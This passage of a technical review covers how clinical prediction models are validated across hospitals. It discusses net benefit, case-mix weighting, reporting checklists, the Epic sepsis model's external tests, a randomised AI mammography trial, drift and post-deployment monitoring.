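For each outside hospital, researchers should report the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), the calibration slope and a plot of observed against predicted risk. If they correct one model's average risk using local outcomes, they should do the same for the other and report both models' results before and after the correction.

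Net benefit measures how useful a model is for a particular decision. It depends on the threshold z, the risk at which a doctor would treat:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × z/(1 − z)

TP is the number of patients the model flags who have the disease, FP is the number it flags who don't, and N is the total number of patients. With a threshold z of 10%, z/(1 − z) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment.

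In a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. A well-calibrated model flags 300 people at the 10% threshold, including 80 with the disease. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.220/9 = 0.056. A second model ranks the patients identically but halves every predicted risk, so it flags only 150, including 60 with the disease. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.090/9 = 0.050. The models have the same AUROC, but the second has a lower net benefit, equivalent to about six fewer true positives per 1,000 patients.

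A model also has to do better than treating everyone or treating nobody. In the heart-attack study, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found the model beat the better of these two options by 0.017 at a 5% threshold. At 2%, its advantage was only 0.001, and the interval included zero. Someone who would treat at a risk of 2% would treat nearly everyone, so a model has little to add. A fair comparison therefore needs a range of thresholds that doctors would use, agreed before the test.

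### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for patients under 70 and 70% accurate for older ones, at both the original hospital and a new one. If half the original patients and a fifth of the new ones are under 70, its accuracy falls from 80% to 74% because of case mix alone. To adjust, researchers can weight each younger patient at the new hospital by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each older one by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which brings the accuracy back to 80%.

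Real patients differ in many ways at once. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, measure similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on patients from the original hospitals, it rebuilds the records of similar patients well and those of unusual patients badly. The size of the error therefore measures how unusual a patient is. For the adjustment, each new patient's weight is

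weight = similarity to the original patients / similarity to the new hospital's patients

Researchers used records of 10,693 people who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test set. Their main measure was the Brier score.

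For four of the five hospitals, the unadjusted result differed from the internal test. Weighting reduced or removed the gap for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so differences between patients probably explain most of it. The gap at Hospital 5 remained. Mortality there was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with the same measurements may therefore have had a different risk of death at Hospital 5, which weighting can't correct. Weighting also can't make up for types of patient who are missing from the new hospital.

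Azizmalayeri and colleagues also divided each outside hospital's patients into familiar and unusual groups. The Brier score was worse for the unusual group at all five hospitals, but some of the difference could reflect higher mortality rather than a worse model. If 3% of patients die and a model predicts a 3% risk for everyone, its Brier score is 0.029. If 6% die and it predicts 6% for everyone, the score is 0.056, although the model is no worse at distinguishing patients. AUROCs also differed between the groups, but they too depend on case mix.

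Researchers comparing two models should apply the same patient weights to both. If the black box's larger drop in performance disappears after weighting, the change in patients probably caused it. If it remains, hospital-specific patterns are a more likely cause. A hospital choosing a model should still rely mainly on the unweighted results, because they measure performance on the patients it treats.

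### When two successful tests mislead

Tests at several outside hospitals can be nearly identical if the hospitals' patients are alike. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins to 62% in Graz.

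A study that tests models at only two sites can miss poor calibration at a third. Models trained at Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where 25% and 24% of patients were alive without a recurrence, but the error was almost 0.35 in Graz.

Calibration was generally worse when the training and test hospitals differed more. The rank correlation was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Each figure comes from 20 pairs of hospitals, but all the pairs are drawn from the same five hospitals, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the published p-values.

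Good calibration at a similar hospital doesn't guarantee a useful model. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, where patients were also at fairly low risk, but most of its predictions lay between 20% and 45%. Its net benefit was about the same as that of treating everyone.

Outside hospitals should differ from the source and from each other in case mix and in how common the outcome is. Bertsimas and colleagues tested Cox regression, single trees and random forests but mostly averaged the three, so their results don't show whether the readable models transferred better.

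### Accuracy on the line

How much accuracy a model loses on shifted data also depends on its accuracy on the internal test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. They plotted each model's internal accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Older methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as deep networks, and changing the settings or the amount of training data only moved a model along it.

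Where such a line exists, a fair question is whether the interpretable model lies above it. Effective robustness measures this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from the internal test

Suppose black boxes with 85% internal accuracy usually reach 75% at a new hospital, and those with 90% usually reach 82%. An interpretable model that scores 85% internally and 78% at the new hospital has an effective robustness of three percentage points, the difference between its 78% and the 75% usual for black boxes with the same internal accuracy. Its accuracy drops by seven points, compared with eight for the stronger black boxes and ten for the weaker ones. The stronger black boxes are still the most accurate at the new hospital.

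On medical images, internal and external accuracy may not follow a line at all. Miller and colleagues' exceptions include Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from several hospitals. Models with 95% internal accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and the spread persisted when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Yang and colleagues' later tests, which reversed the link between shortcut and label, are another exception. For both X-rays and skin lesions, the ViT was the most accurate model with the original link and the least accurate with the reversed one.

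Researchers can check for a line by training several black boxes on different fractions of the patients, with several random starts for each. If the points form a line, researchers can use it to estimate how well a black box with the same internal accuracy as the interpretable model would do on unseen patients. If the points scatter, as they did on Camelyon17, either model could come out ahead by luck when each is run only once. Pretraining can also shift the line, as it did for the wildlife pictures, which is another reason to give both models the same pretrained network.

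### What the reporting standards require

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It applies to regression and machine learning alike. Among other things, it asks researchers to:

- justify the sample size, separately for training and testing;
- describe how they tuned each model;
- identify differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, measurements and outcome;
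- explain how they examined variation in performance between hospitals, and report any results;
- give enough detail of the full model for others to test it;
- say where to find the protocol and registration, or state that there are none.

TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers disclose, so a badly designed study can comply if the researchers report its faults. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the design itself, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions about testing cover whether the sample was large enough and whether the researchers handled missing data properly and measured calibration, ranking and net benefit. They also cover data leakage, which here means that information from the training stage reached the test, not that a concept score carried extra information.

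Some of the studies described earlier would do badly on these questions. One PROBAST+AI question is whether researchers who artificially balanced the numbers of sick and healthy patients tested the model on unbalanced data. In their coagulation study, Dong and colleagues balanced the test data as well as the training data. It would be hard to show that the 25-person Alzheimer's test had a large enough sample.

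Neither checklist is specific to comparisons between interpretable and black-box models. TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers tuned each model but doesn't require equal tuning effort, and neither checklist includes training a black box on the same concept labels, so a study could satisfy both and still give one model an unfair advantage.

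## From a held-out cohort to use in a hospital

The doctors who treated the patients in a held-out cohort usually didn't see the model's predictions. Once a hospital starts using a model, doctors can follow its advice, ignore it or order tests they would otherwise have skipped, so even a well-designed test on stored records can't show how useful the model will be. A readable formula doesn't guarantee success. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a logistic regression for sepsis before an independent test found that it missed most cases. A black box for reading mammograms did well in a trial that randomised about 106,000 women.

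### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US medical-records software company, built an alert for it. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression, which is fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It uses inputs including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures to produce a score from 0 to 100.

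The model was simple in form. The public could not see its proprietary formula, but the hospitals that bought it apparently could. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes a spokesperson who said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians add that doctors could hover over the score to see which measurements it used.

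Tests of this first version gave very different results.

| Test | How researchers identified sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Five hospitals in Colorado | Diagnosis codes | 0.73 |
| Michigan | Clinical criteria, partly combined with codes | 0.63 |
| Greenville, South Carolina | Diagnosis codes | 0.83 |

The Michigan result comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged just 183 whom doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s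 Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors who responded to every high score would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

*Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Epic Sepsis Model caught 86% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 5 across 11,512 hospital stays in Greenville. About a third of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

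### Why the results disagreed

Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing. A diagnosis code applies to a whole hospital stay, so it can't show whether a high score came before or after doctors recognised the sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, in which the model's AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, when they used only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

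The researchers suspect that the model was detecting doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the patient's record, which is the model's input. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

External validation can easily miss this shortcut, because doctors everywhere treat suspected sepsis in similar ways. A reader of the formula could have noticed that antibiotics raised the score and asked why, but the weights alone wouldn't have shown how poorly the model predicted sepsis without such clues. The researchers learned that by discarding the later predictions.

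Hospitals also differ in how hard sepsis is to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

### The second version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a black box made of boosted trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 stays at four US health systems, using only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site. When the researchers used only predictions from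 before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

Here a black box clearly outperformed a readable formula at new hospitals, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type. All four sites had fine-tuned the trees on local patients, and Epic had changed other parts of the method in response to criticism. A logistic regression refitted to the same local patients would have been a fairer comparison.

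False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the AUROC there excludes them.

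### A black box in a randomised trial

The Swedish mammography trial tested Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network for images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

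| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial. Sánchez (2026) summarises that analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, along with a 44% fall in the number of readings. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers could therefore rule out an increase of more than 20%, the most they had said they would accept, but they couldn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

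No stored cohort could have produced these results. When radiologists judge a mammogram normal, the woman has no biopsy. If software later flags that image, researchers can't tell whether it has found an early cancer or raised a false alarm, unless the cancer is eventually diagnosed. In the trial, radiologists could recall the women they were worried about and find out whether they had cancer.

Stored images also can't show how radiologists will respond. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. Two radiologists then checked whether it had marked the right place. Such a study can identify cancers the software might have helped find, but it can't show whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the mark. Every woman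 in it had cancer, so it can't measure how often the system raises false alarms in women without cancer.

Randomisation also makes the two groups alike in age, risk and period, which removes the need for case-mix adjustment. The Greenville sepsis study was not randomised. After the hospital switched its alerts on, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among high-scoring patients who hadn't yet received antibiotics. Other improvements in care over the same months could explain part of that fall, and Cull and colleagues call for a more rigorous study.

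The Swedish trial was limited to one national programme and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so it can't show whether an interpretable model would have done as well.

### Drift and new versions

A held-out cohort covers a single period, and a model's calibration can worsen afterwards, as EuroSCORE's did. The model can change as well as the patients. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A programme that sends only top-scoring examinations to two radiologists would therefore treat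 some women differently after an update, and the trial's results may not apply exactly to the newer version.

### Changes in what staff record

Jeanselme and colleagues use the term clinical presence for the pattern of which tests staff order and when. Let X be a patient's true measurements, O the list of those that staff recorded, E the time since the last record and Y the outcome. In a clinical presence shift, the recording pattern q(E, O) changes, but the distribution of true measurements, q(X), and the distribution of outcomes given the measurements and recording pattern, q(Y | X, E, O), stay the same.

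If doctors at one hospital test lactate only in patients who look ill, a missing result there is a sign of low risk. At a hospital whose laboratory closes at night, a missing result may only mean that the patient arrived after it closed, and a model trained at the first hospital would underestimate the risk.

Jeanselme and colleagues studied a naturally occurring difference in test ordering among 31,692 intensive-care patients in Boston. Staff ordered fewer tests for weekend patients who went on to do well than for similar weekday patients. The researchers trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. They called the difference in C-index between the two sets the transfer loss.

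Discarding information about recording patterns didn't help models transfer better in this study, although developers often discard it for that purpose. A network that ignored the patterns had a transfer loss of 0.016. The loss was 0.011 both for a network that received them as inputs and for DeepJoint, the researchers' own design, which also learns to predict which tests come next and when.

These differences are too small to be conclusive, because the standard deviations were about 0.01. The measure also counts any change in performance after the move as a loss, even an improvement. And a weekend is a milder change than a new hospital. When a model was moved from Boston to other US hospitals, such information made its predictions slightly worse.

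Switching a model on can itself cause a clinical presence shift, since a doctor who sees a high score may order more tests.

### When predictions change treatment

A model can look less accurate when its predictions lead doctors to treat patients successfully. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model gives 100 people a 40% risk of death and the other 900 a 2% risk. If doctors never see the predictions, 40 of the first group and 18 of the second die, and the AUROC is 0.81. If doctors see the predictions and treat the first group, halving their risk, 20 of them die instead of 40. The AUROC then falls to 0.72, and the model appears to overestimate that group's risk by a factor of two.

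Refitting the model to the new outcomes could then do harm. The refitted model would estimate a 20% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold were 30%, they would no longer trigger alerts and might no longer get the extra treatment.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt doctors to do both, and it would then count as correct even if the patient's organs were failing for another reason. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so any effect of having alerts at all would have been present before the change.

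### Thresholds

Unlike an AUROC, an alert depends on a threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

Thresholds also affect how people judge a study. Epic objected to the first Michigan test partly because a threshold of 6 produced too many false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced them, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases at 6.

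### How doctors use advice

An accurate model doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

Doctors can also follow wrong advice. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in practice.

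A missing warning can also mislead. In a small study of ten British screening readers, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when they used an AI system that had missed those cancers.

### Do readable concepts help doctors catch errors?

There seems to be no direct evidence that readable concepts help doctors catch a model's errors at a new hospital. Bohlen and colleagues found the reversed effects of oxygen and albumin by comparing curves from Dresden and Boston, but they had data from both cities and did not test whether a doctor with only one set of curves would notice the reversal. AsymMirai's developers used its heat maps to explain some false alarms, but this does not show that doctors could do the same. Predictions improved when He and colleagues replaced a model's concepts with the true ones, but this assumes that a doctor always knows which concept is wrong.

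Interpretable models may help doctors in practice. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its output, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image, though nobody has tested this directly. A concept such as "fluid around the lungs" is easy to check in this way, but so are the marks made by Transpara, a black-box model, so the benefit may not require an interpretable model.

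In the experiment with false suggestions, radiologists received a standard rating of how suspicious each mammogram looked. They often followed false ratings even though they could have checked them against the mammogram in front of them. A wrong concept might persuade a doctor in the same way. Sánchez similarly argues that post-hoc explanations can increase trust without helping anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones.

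Some failures also can't be detected from a single patient. Epic's clinicians wrote that tens of thousands of their colleagues could see what went into the sepsis score. But a doctor who checks those inputs for one patient can't learn that the model misses two-thirds of cases, because finding that out requires counting missed cases across many patients.

A direct test would randomly assign doctors at a new hospital to see a prediction alone, a prediction with its concepts, or a black box's prediction with a heat map. The researchers would count how many wrong predictions each group rejected and how many correct ones, because a doctor who rejected every prediction would catch every error.

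### Validating once or repeatedly

Some researchers want repeated local validation to replace one-off external validation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test a model at each site before use and to keep checking it while it is in use. The main argument is that success at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee success at the next. The second version of Epic's model supports this, because its AUROC and best threshold both varied widely across four health systems.

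*From bedside to bench* agrees that validation must be repeated as patients and care change, and that no tool is ever "fully validated". It still describes external validation as essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place where it was developed, because such validation shows whether the link between measurements and outcomes holds elsewhere.

Local validation also has weaknesses. A small hospital may have too few patients, since measuring calibration to within 10% can take several thousand. A model that relies on a local shortcut, such as the way one department's X-ray machine stores its images, could pass every local test until the hospital replaces the machine. Once the model is in use, its effect on treatment also distorts the validation results.

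*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that the evidence should match the model's intended use. A hospital that builds a model for itself may need only local tests on later patients, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs external validation. This seems right, because a hospital choosing between products needs results from many places to know which is likely to work, and local results to set the threshold and check whether the chosen product works there.

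### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its predictions. Researchers record each prediction and compare it with what later happens to the patient. Greenville did this with the first Epic model before switching the alerts on.

A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on stored records can miss. A stored record may list a blood result under the time a nurse drew the sample, even if the result reached the computer two hours later, so a test on stored data would let the model use that result too early. In a silent trial, the model can use only data that has already arrived. The hospital can also count how many alerts a threshold would produce before staff have to respond to them.

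Staff can't react to the predictions in a silent trial, so it avoids feedback but can't show whether the alerts would help. Comparing two models silently is also difficult if a hospital already depends on one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals needed working alerts, so only the old version ran that way.

The next step is to introduce the model in a way that allows a fair comparison. If randomising patients is impractical because the same doctors would treat both groups, hospitals can start using the model at different times, in random order. Sánchez describes such a trial at four stroke centres, where an automated alert for blocked arteries shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes.

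### Monitoring a model in use

A hospital can spot some problems quickly by counting alerts. If a model normally raises alerts for 5% of patients, a hospital with 1,000 patients a week should expect about 50 alerts, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 36 or above 64. A jump to 100 suggests that something has changed, perhaps the units in which a blood test is reported. Hospitals can track the average and the number of missing values for each measurement in the same way.

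Changes in accuracy take longer to detect because measuring accuracy requires outcomes. For a five-year cancer risk, the hospital may not learn the outcome until long after it has replaced the software. A concept model could let hospitals find some failures sooner, because radiologists can check whether a mass has a spiky edge without waiting for the outcome. Monthly checks on a random sample of images would reveal a failing concept detector years before cancer outcomes did. These checks would not reveal a change in the link between the concepts and cancer.

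Hospitals can also monitor doctors. Sánchez proposes recording how often doctors override the model and testing how well they work without it, though neither measure has yet been shown to improve safety. Results from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy give one reason to test unaided skill. In procedures without the software, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. If the software caused it, doctors could perform worse after a hospital switched off a failing model than they did before it was introduced.
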